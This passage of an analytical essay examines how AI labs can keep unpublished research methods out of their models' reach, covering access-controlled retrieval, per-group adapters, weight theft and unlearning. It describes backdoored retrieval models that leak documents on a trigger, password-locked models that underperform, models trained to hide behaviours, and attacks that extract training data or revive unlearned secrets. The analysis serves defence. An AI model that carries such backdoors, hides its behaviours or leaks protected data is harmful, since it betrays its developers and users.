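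A filter that searches outgoing text for secrets would probably miss that date. Bhatt and colleagues therefore extend their rule to everyone involved in an exchange. When the assistant drafts a reply to Bob, it may use only documents that both Alice and Bob are allowed to read, unless Alice explicitly agrees to more. It may use a fine-tuned model only if both are allowed to use it, and if Bob is an outsider it must use a public one.

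For a lab, this rule would cover people who only read a model's finished work. Anyone can read what an agent writes for open-source training software, so the agent could fetch only public documents. It then couldn't put the recipe's settings in the software's defaults, but it would also lose the internal knowledge that might have made it good at the job. Stopping an attack like CamoLeak would require either counting anyone whose text the assistant reads as "involved" or blocking the channels through which the assistant can send data out.

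Retrieved documents can also leak because someone has tampered with the model. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes models that behave normally until a trigger appears, then write out the retrieved documents in a disguised form that the attacker can decode. In one example, the user asked only for the dates of a golf tournament, and the disguised output contained phone numbers and addresses from the email the system had retrieved. A lab that builds its internal assistant on weights from an outside source has to consider this risk, particularly if the assistant's output leaves the lab.

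All of these checks rely on correct access lists. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Microsoft Copilot customers had found the tool could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. A document with an overly generous access list may go unnoticed for years when people have to know where to look, but a good search tool finds it the first time someone asks a relevant question.

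### Separate weights for separate groups

A lab that trains on its research can keep some of the access control that retrieval offers by storing each group's knowledge in a separate set of weights. The method that takes the least compute is to train a small LoRA adapter for each group.

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained one add-on for each of 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group. For each question, a selector picked the best-matching add-on among those the user was allowed to use. The researchers measured how well the model predicted the second half of a document from the first, using perplexity (lower is better). Mistral 7B's perplexity was 1.9 with access to the right add-on and 28.2 without it. Removing a document meant retraining only one add-on, which had less than 0.1% as many weights as the model.

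A perplexity as low as 1.9 is good for cleared users, but it also suggests that the add-on stores much of its documents' wording. The lab should therefore guard the add-on as carefully as the documents.

People who belong to several groups are harder to serve. Fleshman and colleagues' selector chose the right add-on 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, and blending the best three gave Mistral a perplexity of 43.0. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compared three solutions. Running several add-ons and averaging their effects broke down beyond two groups. Merging the add-ons into one degraded more slowly. Training a new add-on for each combination of groups worked best, but ten groups have up to 1,023 combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, though they say their methods don't scale well beyond a handful of groups.

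The third solution resembles the biclique method but uses an add-on instead of a whole model. Ana and Ben would share an add-on trained on the recipe and the style guide, and Chen would use one trained on the style guide.

To check that the groups' data was kept separate, Jayaraman and colleagues tested whether they could tell from a model's predictions which group's add-on was active. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best test on each of five datasets scored 0.99 or 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. A high score is good here because it means the add-ons hold different data. But the score is an average over whole groups of documents. If someone had pasted the recipe into one page of the style guide, Chen's add-on would contain it and the score would barely change.

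*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses larger detachable parts. The model, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several blocks of weights, called experts. Each data owner copies the public expert and trains the copy on their private data while the rest of the public model stays fixed. The private data therefore affects only that expert and its entry in the router, so removing both removes the data's influence completely.

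Adding seven such experts raised the average test score from 42.4 to 52.4. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with three experts scored 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together, using twice the computing power. Keeping the data separate therefore lowered the score slightly. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

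Shi and colleagues also tried to extract training data by giving the models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents, with ten attempts at each. The public model, which had not been trained on them, reproduced 0.1%. The mathematics expert reproduced 1.6% by itself and 0.7% as part of FlexOlmo. For sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy, though that method has difficulty protecting a secret that many documents share.

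Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, about 600,000 times the recipe's 80,000, so a lab might train an expert for a whole division but would need something like LoRA for a single project. The more groups it separates, the more experts or adapters it has to train, store and guard. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to add-ons for each role and proposes controlling permissions without fine-tuning.

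### Models that answer according to permission

Another approach is to train one model on everything but limit what it reveals to each user. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues) adds to each question a subtle signal that depends on who is asking, and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the signal marks an authorized user. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes earlier models that imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a secret password.

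These methods serve many groups with one set of weights, which takes far fewer resources than an add-on for each combination. But the recipe is in the weights whoever is asking, and only the model's trained behaviour keeps it from Chen. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess to hidden behaviours, an investigator still found most of the behaviours that the models had learned from documents. Someone with the weights could also train the restriction away. Just telling the model whom to answer is weaker still, and Jayaraman and colleagues found it ineffective.

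*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses a key in the prompt to choose which of the model's separate add-ons answers. A user without the key therefore gets a different set of trained weights, not just a refusal. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't control what each add-on has learned. An add-on meant for everyone could still reveal confidential information if its training documents contained any.

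### How transcripts bring secrets back into the weights

A lab that keeps the recipe out of training and relies on retrieval can still end up with the recipe in its model. When Ana asks for help with a training run, the assistant fetches the configuration file, and the session's transcript then contains the file, her questions and the assistant's explanation of the rule. If the lab later fine-tunes its assistant on transcripts, the recipe goes into the weights. Chen can then ask the assistant about the recipe, and the permission check won't run because the system isn't fetching a document.

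Transcripts also add copies of a file's contents. If 20 engineers each launch two runs a week with the assistant's help, and each session fetches the file, about 2,000 transcripts a year will contain it, while the original might be in three documents. Removing duplicates wouldn't help much, because the 2,000 conversations would be worded differently, and that variety would make the rule easier to learn.

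How the lab prepares the transcripts strongly affects whether the model memorizes the settings in them. OpenAI's experiments with planted codes suggest that a model tends to copy settings it can see in its input and to memorize settings it can't. Training only on the assistant's replies, with the fetched file still in the input, is closer to teaching the model to copy. If the lab removes the fetched files, as a precaution or to save space, but keeps replies that quote them, the model becomes more likely to memorize the settings.

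A lab can extend Bhatt and colleagues' rule to transcripts by letting people read a transcript only if they have access to everything in it. Ana and Ben could read a session that fetched the recipe and the style guide, but Chen could not, and only a model for people with the same access could be trained on that session. An agent that opens 300 files in an afternoon might produce a transcript that only two people may read. The most informative sessions would often be the most restricted, so the lab would have to leave many of them out of the training data for any widely shared model.

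The permissions of fetched documents also don't cover what Ana types from memory. For that, the lab can use a classifier, which will make some mistakes, or treat everything written by people on a restricted project as restricted. The same applies to notes and summaries that the assistant writes and someone saves in an open folder, where the retrieval system can find them for Chen without further training. The lab should record which documents each session fetches as it runs, because a paraphrase of the recipe doesn't show where it came from.

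## Whether a stolen research model carries its developer's methods

Access lists, separate add-ons and query limits protect the staged-training recipe only while people use the model through the lab's own systems. Someone who steals the weights bypasses all of them. What the thief can then learn about the lab's methods depends on what any model's weights reveal and on what the lab added by training this one on its own research.

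### What any model's weights reveal

Running a model requires knowing how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect, so the stolen files reveal its architecture, including any new design the lab has kept secret. The files also include the vocabulary, the list of tokens the model can read and write. Developers usually build this list by counting which strings are common in a large body of text, so a token for the name of an unreleased tool would suggest that the text included internal code.

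Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. They list architectural designs, training algorithms, data strategies and scaling laws (which predict how performance grows with computing power and data) among the insights that apply before and during training. A thief can read the architecture from the stolen files. The other three shaped the weights but left no plain record in them.

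Training data leaves traces that a thief can partly use. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, looked for public text that could stand in for a developer's private fine-tuning data. Their attacker has the weights from before fine-tuning and after it, and subtracts one from the other to get the total change. Training on any single passage would push the weights in some direction, which the attacker can calculate. The method picks passages whose combined push points the same way as the total change. In symbols, it looks for the set *B* of passages that maximizes

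Σ *u*(*x*) · (θ_after − θ_before), summed over the passages *x* in *B*,

where *u*(*x*) is the push from passage *x*, and the product is large when the two directions agree.

In one test, a small GPT-2 model had been fine-tuned on private data to sort news articles into four topics. Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled them with the fine-tuned model, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on them. This copy sorted 80.1% of articles correctly, compared with 65.6% for a copy trained on randomly chosen passages and 88.3% for one trained on the private data. On film reviews the gain over random passages was smaller, from 55.2% to 63.8%, and training on the private data gave 80.9%.

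Training on the chosen passages had much of the same effect as training on the private data, though the passages didn't closely resemble it. On a measure of distance between sets of texts, they were 1.07 from the private data, against 1.11 for random passages and about 0.69 for a set made up entirely of real training examples. The method can't recover the lab's recipe, because it only selects from text the thief already has. It did better when that text included some of the real training data, so a thief who also had some of the lab's documents might learn which of them the lab had trained on.

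Other training data can be extracted more directly. Chat models learn special markers that show where a user's message begins, and these usually appear only in the training that follows pretraining. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a conversation. The model wrote a user's question and answered it, and many of the results closely matched examples from its training data.

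One result was a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same wording and correct answer as the training example, but different numbers in the four wrong options. The pair scored 0.70 on a character-by-character comparison, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorization, and 0.99 on a comparison of embeddings. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching characters would undercount what they extracted by a factor of at least ten. Their baseline was the same model with a shorter prompt, though, so some matches may be questions that any model trained on similar mathematics could write.

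They then generated about 930,000 examples, filtered them with another model, and used them in place of the original data to fine-tune a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights:

| Test | Fine-tuned on the original data | Fine-tuned on extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
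| IFE (following precise instructions) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The same approach worked on a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of teaching it to predict text. After that training, the model was about a million times more likely to generate some of the training questions, and it could reproduce some of them word for word. A lab might well build practice tasks for its research agents from past experiments. This result suggests the agents could retain the wording of those tasks, even though training rewards only the solutions.

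Fine-tuning a model on a single subject leaves traces that can be detected even when the model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned this way, including some trained on false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and compared their activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces for every token. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference across all the texts.

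They read this difference in two ways. One method converts it into the words it most resembles, which for a baking model included "Culinary" and the Korean words for art and science. The other scales up the difference and adds it to the model's activations as it writes. When they asked the baking model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a method for baking cakes.

GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had trained on. With these readings and five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them. Without the readings, it managed 39% even with 50 questions. It earned at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30% of the models with the readings and on 1% without them. (*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) sets an AI a harder version of this puzzle, in which it must name the kind of text a small model trained on from the middle layers' weights,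 without running them. A thief would face no such restriction.)

Minder and colleagues think these marks appear because the training documents are so alike. If every document is about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by predicting text about cakes from the first word. Mixing in one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the marks considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2, the grade for identifying the broad subject. Broad training like that used to turn a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

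A lab's internal corpus is broad, so a model trained on all of it would probably show a thief only that it was trained on a lot of AI research. An add-on trained on one project could reveal more because it is narrow. Giving each project its own add-on keeps the recipe from Chen, but a thief who stole Ana's add-on and the model it attaches to could compare the model with and without the add-on. Before asking any questions, the thief might see words about stalled scores and harder data, which would help them decide what to ask. Forty documents may be too few to produce such a clear signal, since Minder and colleagues found that fewer training examples weakened it.

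An add-on is also easier to steal because it is much smaller. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes of storage. An add-on with a thousandth as many weights would take up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

### What weights ordinarily leave out

A finished model doesn't record how its weights changed during training. Morris and colleagues ran into this limit because they had only the starting and final weights. Related methods work better when they can follow the weights through training, so the researchers approximated the intermediate weights with a straight line between the two. The staged-training recipe covers when the data changed and what triggered the change, which happened between those two points.

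Weights don't ordinarily show the training code, the failed experiments or the reasons for a choice either, and these can be expensive to obtain. For example, anyone can download the weights of V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but nobody can read from them which experiments failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that DeepSeek reported a computing cost of $5.6 million for V3's final training run, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts have estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, which covers much besides experiments on V3 but gives some idea of how much the final-run figure leaves out.

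A model trained on a lab's internal corpus can learn the lab's methods, so it might be able to explain how the lab trains its models, including earlier versions of itself.

### Four premises

The argument that stealing the model means stealing the recipe needs four things to be true:

1. The lab trained the model on the recipe.
2. The thief can get the recipe out.
3. The thief can tell it from things the model makes up.
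4. The thief has the computing power, data and staff to use it.

If any of the four premises is false, the thief has a capable model but no usable recipe. Someone who thinks each premise is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should think there is about a 24% chance that all four are true.

Google has trained models on its engineers' code and reviews, but there is no public evidence that any lab has trained one on its unpublished methods for building AI. A careful lab might leave such methods out of the training data or try to remove them from the model later. RAND's benchmarks include "controlled use of algorithmic insights as training data" at the second of five security levels, which is meant to stop little more than opportunistic professional hackers. The methods can also enter the weights by accident if the lab trains on transcripts from its AI assistants.

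Barbero and colleagues' method adds to what a thief can already do with the weights, because the thief doesn't need to know what to ask. Suppose a lab fine-tunes a model on a million internal documents, 40 of them about the recipe, and the model then writes similar documents in the same proportions. A million samples would include about 40 on the recipe. At roughly 900 tokens each, the average for the examples Barbero and colleagues kept, they would cost about $9,000 in total at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. A second model could sort the samples by subject.

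The assumption about proportions is the weak point. Barbero and colleagues found that some training examples were reproduced much more faithfully than others, especially those that appeared in several versions or resembled text from earlier in training. The recipe appears in several versions, since 40 documents discuss it, but it probably doesn't resemble earlier training text, because the details that make it unusual aren't public. Plain documents also lack the conversation markers that made OLMo 2 produce its training data. A thief would need a substitute, such as a heading that all of the lab's design documents share.

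Someone who extracts a recipe from a stolen model also needs to know whether the model invented it. Barbero and colleagues could check their extracted examples against the real training data. They could also train a model on the examples without knowing which were genuine, since an invented arithmetic question with a correct answer is still useful for training. A recipe can't be used this way, because even one altered number could ruin the configuration file, whereas four did no harm to the multiple-choice question.

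Among a million generated documents, many would describe experiments that never happened. Comparing the stolen model's answers with those of public models works poorly for the file's three unusual settings. It works better for the failed alternative, because consistent advice against fixed schedules is informative even if the model's explanations are all invented.

**Using it.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is worth little to someone who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though such a thief might sell it. The staged-training recipe demands a lot, because its advantage appears mainly in large runs. (The warning against fixed schedules is the cheapest part to use, since acting on it means not doing something.)

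The better a lab guards its model weights, the more likely it is that anyone who steals them is backed by a state with large resources, which can probably supply computing power too. RAND ranks attackers by the resources they can commit to an operation. A leading state-backed group might commit the equivalent of 100 people for a year and $10 million to an ordinary operation, and the most capable states might commit 1,000 people and $1 billion to a top priority. An insider who copies the weights may have no computing power, but may also be able to read the original documents and so have little need for the model.

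On this evidence, a state-backed thief with a model trained on the whole corpus would have a reasonable chance of learning the recipe's idea and the warning, if the model had learned them, but a poor chance of getting a configuration file good enough to justify a large training run.

### Guarding the weights and guarding the insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between stealing a model's weights and stealing a research insight. Stolen weights give immediate capability, because the thief can run and fine-tune the model without doing any research. A stolen insight gives a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to one model after another. The researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole that technique before it was published would have had no model to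 deploy, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. A stolen internal research model might provide both advantages.

RAND has one scale of five security levels for weights and another for insights, and each level should stop attackers with the same number. It allows that a company might keep its weights at level 4, which should withstand most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, while keeping its insights at level 2, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Once the company trains on the recipe, the recipe is on both sides of that split. Against theft, a secret is only as safe as its least protected copy:

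| Level guarding the documents | Level guarding the weights | Recipe's protection before training on it | Recipe's protection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

For the company in RAND's example, shown in the first row, training a model on its own research makes the recipe no easier to steal, because a thief who wants only the recipe will go for the documents. But a thief who steals the model may now also be able to recover the recipe from it, without a second operation. The company can therefore no longer assume that a thief who takes its weights gets only one model.

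The last row is the worst case. RAND's framework should prevent it, because each security level for insights includes the measures of the same-numbered level for weights. A lab could still end up there by treating a project's add-on, or a smaller model distilled from the main one, as less sensitive than the main model.

The middle row is less safe than it looks. At level 4, RAND wants projects separated strictly enough that an employee planted by a foreign government would reach only one area of research. A model trained on every project puts all those areas into one set of files. The weight level also restricts only who can copy the files. Anyone who can question the model can learn from its answers, and a research model is of little use unless many researchers can question it.

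The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that smuggling out a full set through a side channel, such as a computer's electromagnetic emissions, is impractical, whereas a few lines of code or a short conversation can carry a valuable insight. A recipe contained in 2 terabytes of weights is therefore hard to smuggle out, unless someone asks the model the right question and it states the recipe in a sentence.

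### Is the recipe the main loss?

Two other accounts of the theft make the memorized recipe look unimportant. In one, the thief has gained something close to a research worker. The thief could run many copies of the model, as OpenAI does with its research agents, to rediscover the recipe and find methods the lab never found. The lab would then lose nearly as much if the stolen model had never seen its internal corpus.

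This argument is persuasive for ideas that anyone can test with little compute. But agents experimenting at small scale would conclude that fixed schedules work, and the thief would discover the mistake by wasting as many months of computing as the lab did. Research skill doesn't replace a result that only a large run can produce, and a model that had learned from the post-mortems might let the thief skip that run.

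A thief could instead get the same secrets more easily from people and code. RAND's experts consistently put human sources first, which includes recruiting staff, tricking them or just listening to them talk. Workshop participants said even an idea as important as the attention mechanism in today's language models could leak in conversation at a party. The experts judged several routes feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. RAND also cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, in which testers captured sensitive information just by looking at what was visible. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and in about half of them within 15 minutes.

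A developer can reveal a great deal by mistake, without any attacker. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in an update of Claude Code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files on the company's cloud storage, and people had copied the code across GitHub within hours. The code revealed features that Anthropic had built but not released, along with internal data on model performance. Anthropic blamed human error and said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. It was the second such leak in just over a year.

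A leak like that gives rivals the exact text, so they don't have to extract it from a model or wonder whether the model made it up. But the leaked material was less like a training recipe, because Claude Code is the software around a model that lets it work on a programmer's files. RAND's definition of an insight does cover such "scaffolding and harnesses", but outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, and Axios mentions no training code in the archive.

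RAND's ranking of human sources is good evidence that people leak insights, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to extract a method from a set of weights. The 20 experts considered all the ways an insight might escape, and only one of them had expertise in AI research. Four worked in security engineering, four in security leadership and three on human-intelligence attacks.

How much easier it is to get a secret from staff than from a stolen model depends on how many people know it. If 300 engineers use the file containing the recipe, a thief can approach any of them, and most would be easier to use as a source than the model. If only six people know why the fixed schedules failed, and every other project is equally closed, a thief would have to recruit someone in each project to learn what one stolen model might contain. As a lab gets better at protecting its people and documents,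 the model therefore accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk. A lab that separates its projects this way has the most to lose by training a single model on all of its research.

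## Removing internal knowledge before a model is released

If a lab publishes the weights of a model descended from its internal research model, every rival can get them without stealing them. A lab that only sells access to the model's answers reveals less, but to many more people. In both cases, the lab will want to remove the staged-training recipe from the model before releasing it.

### Four things called removal

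The surest method is never to train the released model on the lab's internal research. In a clean-branch release, the lab pretrains a base model on public text, then trains one copy on the internal corpus for its researchers and another on public material for customers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a general version called model branching, in which a developer trains a base model on filtered data and fine-tunes a separate copy for each sensitive subject.

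The other three methods start from a model that has already learned the recipe. In erasure, the lab changes the weights until they no longer contain the recipe. In suppression, the recipe stays in the weights, and the lab trains the model to refuse questions about it. In output filtering, a separate program checks each reply and blocks any that seem to reveal the recipe.

| Method | After the lab publishes the weights | While the model stays on the lab's servers |
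|---|---|---|
| Clean branch | Works | Works |
| Erasure | Works if the knowledge is really gone | Works |
| Suppression | Fails, because anyone can train the refusals away | Helps, but persistent questioning can get past it |
| Output filtering | Fails, because users can run the model without the filter | Helps, but misses paraphrases and code that uses the idea |

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows certain knowledge. Some methods described as unlearning belong in the bottom half of this table. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning for AI agents, separates methods that change the weights from those that act only while the model runs, for example by corrupting its input or editing its activations. Methods in the second group do not harm the model's general ability, but they leave its weights unchanged.

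Suppression is weaker if customers can fine-tune the model, even when it runs on the lab's own servers. Cooper describes experiments in which his co-authors fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles it had memorized in earlier training.

If the lab adds its corpus only by fine-tuning, it can easily keep a clean branch that was never trained on internal data, since it already has the weights from before fine-tuning. If internal code went into pretraining, a clean branch requires another pretraining run. The bigger drawback is that customers get none of the benefit of the internal data. If training on internal work makes a model noticeably better at programming, the lab will be tempted to release that model without the secrets, which requires erasing them from its weights.

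### How unlearning works

The most direct approach is to reverse ordinary training. The developer collects a forget set, which is text the model should lose, and a retain set, which stands for everything it should keep. A method called gradient difference then adjusts the weights to minimize

−(penalty on the forget set) + α × (penalty on the retain set),

where α sets how much the retain set counts. If the model has learned the line "warmup: 3100", this training makes 3100 less and less likely after "warmup:". The first term can fall without limit, so the model may go on getting worse until it damages other abilities, and the second term is there to restrain it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the damage in another way. Its penalty shrinks towards zero once the model finds the unwanted text much less likely than it did at the start, so the pressure fades.

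A second approach, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal computation. The developer picks a random direction *u* and trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, its activations **h** for each token *t* of forget text move towards a fixed multiple of *u*. The quantity to minimize is

Σ ‖**h**(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖², summed over the tokens,

together with a term that keeps activations on other text close to what they were. When the model reads about the recipe, its later layers then receive something close to noise.

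Gradient routing is the technique that *Beyond Data Filtering* uses to steer restricted knowledge into weights that the developer can delete, and it has to be planned before training. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the procedure for language models has three steps:

1. Add extra units to some of the model's layers.
2. Train from scratch, and on text from the forget set reduce or block changes to the original units in those layers, so that the extra units do most of the learning.
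3. Delete the extra units, then train briefly on other text to repair any damage.

Absorption is the tendency of related, unlabelled text to affect the same part of the weights as labelled text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in its activations. The same number came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not confined what the model learned from those words.

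*Beyond Data Filtering* measured how much unlabelled knowledge escapes absorption in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. The developers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is under 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leaked share fell as models grew, but the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

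Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects. They gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private codebase. Switching off a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as training a separate model without the data. The result held for models with up to 5 billion parameters.

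Roland and colleagues trained on about 40 million tokens of text per subject, 500 times as much as the recipe's 40 documents would contain, so their test is closer to confining a whole codebase than confining one method. But if the lab puts its whole corpus in one module, deleting that module removes the useful habits along with the secrets, and customers are no better off than with a clean branch. To release the habits without the recipe, the lab must label the two separately, which is also the difficulty in cleaning the corpus before training.

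Two later papers bring the technique closer to how labs work. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) confines learning to add-ons attached to a frozen pretrained model, which suits a lab that fine-tunes. It tests this on models with up to 32 billion parameters. However, it removes behaviours, and secrets are harder to test for. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model already holds into new, removable experts. It trains those experts on the unwanted text and trains the original experts to work without them, so that the knowledge stored in the original experts decays.

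### Hidden or gone

Researchers commonly test unlearning on three benchmarks from 2024. TOFU uses questions about 200 invented authors, so researchers can compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the questions about some of them. MUSE uses books and news articles to test, among other things, whether a model still repeats the text and whether it still answers questions about it. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

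A good score may only show that the model has stopped giving the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter standard. Let *Y* be the true answer to a question, and let *U*(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

meaning that the final weights carry no information about *Y*. If the recipe's stall threshold had been a different number, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

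Nobody can compute how much information about a set of facts remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger tested for it with an attack. They made the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 unlearn every fact in several sets of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained the model on 628 questions from a set and tested it on 157 others. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal the date of another, so any improvement on the held-back questions must come from knowledge still in the weights.

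On facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered with retraining to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This was true of all three unlearning methods tested (RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers) at settings that preserved the model's other abilities. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports a similar finding from other researchers, who concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does.

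Deeb and Roger's results are more encouraging for fine-tuned facts, and a lab would probably add its corpus by fine-tuning. They taught a model random birthdays, made it unlearn them, and then retrained it on other birthdays. When the unlearning used gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining restored accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to less than 35% of the original model's. Absolute accuracy was therefore also below 35%, compared with up to 31% for a model that had never seen the birthdays. When the unlearning used RMU, recovery stayed high.

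Deeb and Roger warn that they used a single dataset for this and that fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. In another experiment, they taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to survive. After unlearning, accuracy on those birthdays was 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

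Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation and a partial remedy. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the few, and so does retraining. Their approximation for the share of a change that an attacker undoes is

1 − e^(−*c*σ²*T*),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose retraining undoes 99% of a change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining undoes about 4.5%. Xiao and colleagues therefore ignore the main directions when they compute the unlearning objective, so that the changes fall on the others.

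They tested this on the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, using Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 57.6% correctly before unlearning. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with the new objective | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| Best earlier combination | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Best earlier combination with the new objective | 25.9% | 31.6% |

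The new objective by itself barely helped RMU, but it worked well when combined with an older technique that strips the main directions from each weight update. The best combination also left general knowledge almost intact. The model scored 64.7% on a standard test, compared with 65.1% before the removal and 52.8% after RMU. This is real progress in two years, but the model was far smaller than a lab's best and the attacker had a limited budget.

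Models that never learned a subject need more training to acquire it than models made to forget it. *Beyond Data Filtering* removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it took to return the loss on biology to the baseline. It took 13 million tokens after RMU, which is applied to an already trained model, and 92 million after either gradient routing or strict filtering of the training data. Gradient routing used about 5% more computing power.

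### Teaching a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that two models can behave almost identically and still hold different knowledge. They pretrained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's predictions on both languages until the two matched almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English model learned it.

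A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest unlearning first and distilling afterwards. The lab trains a new model to imitate the one whose knowledge it has suppressed, and the new model learns the old one's behavior but not the suppressed knowledge. In their tests, this made all three unlearning methods they tried more resistant to retraining.

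Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the existing one. They shrank the weights, added random noise and distilled until the model recovered its ordinary abilities. More damage gave more protection but took more computing power. At the strongest setting, the result resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power. The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a public model, whose score on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text.

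If removing the knowledge takes 60–80% of the compute of a pretraining run, a lab would often do better to plan a clean branch. But labs distil large models into cheaper ones anyway, and unlearning before that step adds little compute. Distillation can still pass the knowledge on. If the old model refuses to discuss the recipe but still builds the stall rule into training scripts, the new model can learn the rule from those scripts.

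### Fine-tuning that revives old secrets

In Deeb and Roger's test, the attacker has real facts of the same kind as the secret. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tests an attacker who has no such facts, only the model and knowledge of what kind of information it once learned. The researchers trained models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive, then continued training on unrelated text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses.

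The attacker asks the model for people's addresses and collects its guesses, right or wrong. The attacker then keeps the 50 guesses to which the model assigns the highest probability and uses them to fine-tune a small add-on to the model. On one version of GPT-2, this raised the number of recovered addresses from 42 to 63 out of 100. Across six models of up to about 4 billion parameters, the gain ranged from 6 to 21 addresses. The gain persisted when the guesses concerned only people who weren't in the memorized data.

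Li and colleagues then attached the same add-ons to a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses. It got 13 right both before and after, presumably by guessing, since many work addresses follow a pattern. The add-ons had taught nothing about the addresses, and helped only where earlier training had left some trace of them to recover.

The attack worked much less well when the pairs were random, with no pattern connecting a name to its answer. The recipe's three unusual settings are fairly arbitrary too, so this kind of fine-tuning may not recover them. It has not been tested on ideas. The attack also recovered almost nothing more after explicit unlearning with NPO. But asking the model directly still produced 71 of 100 addresses after the milder version of that unlearning, and 32 after the stronger version.

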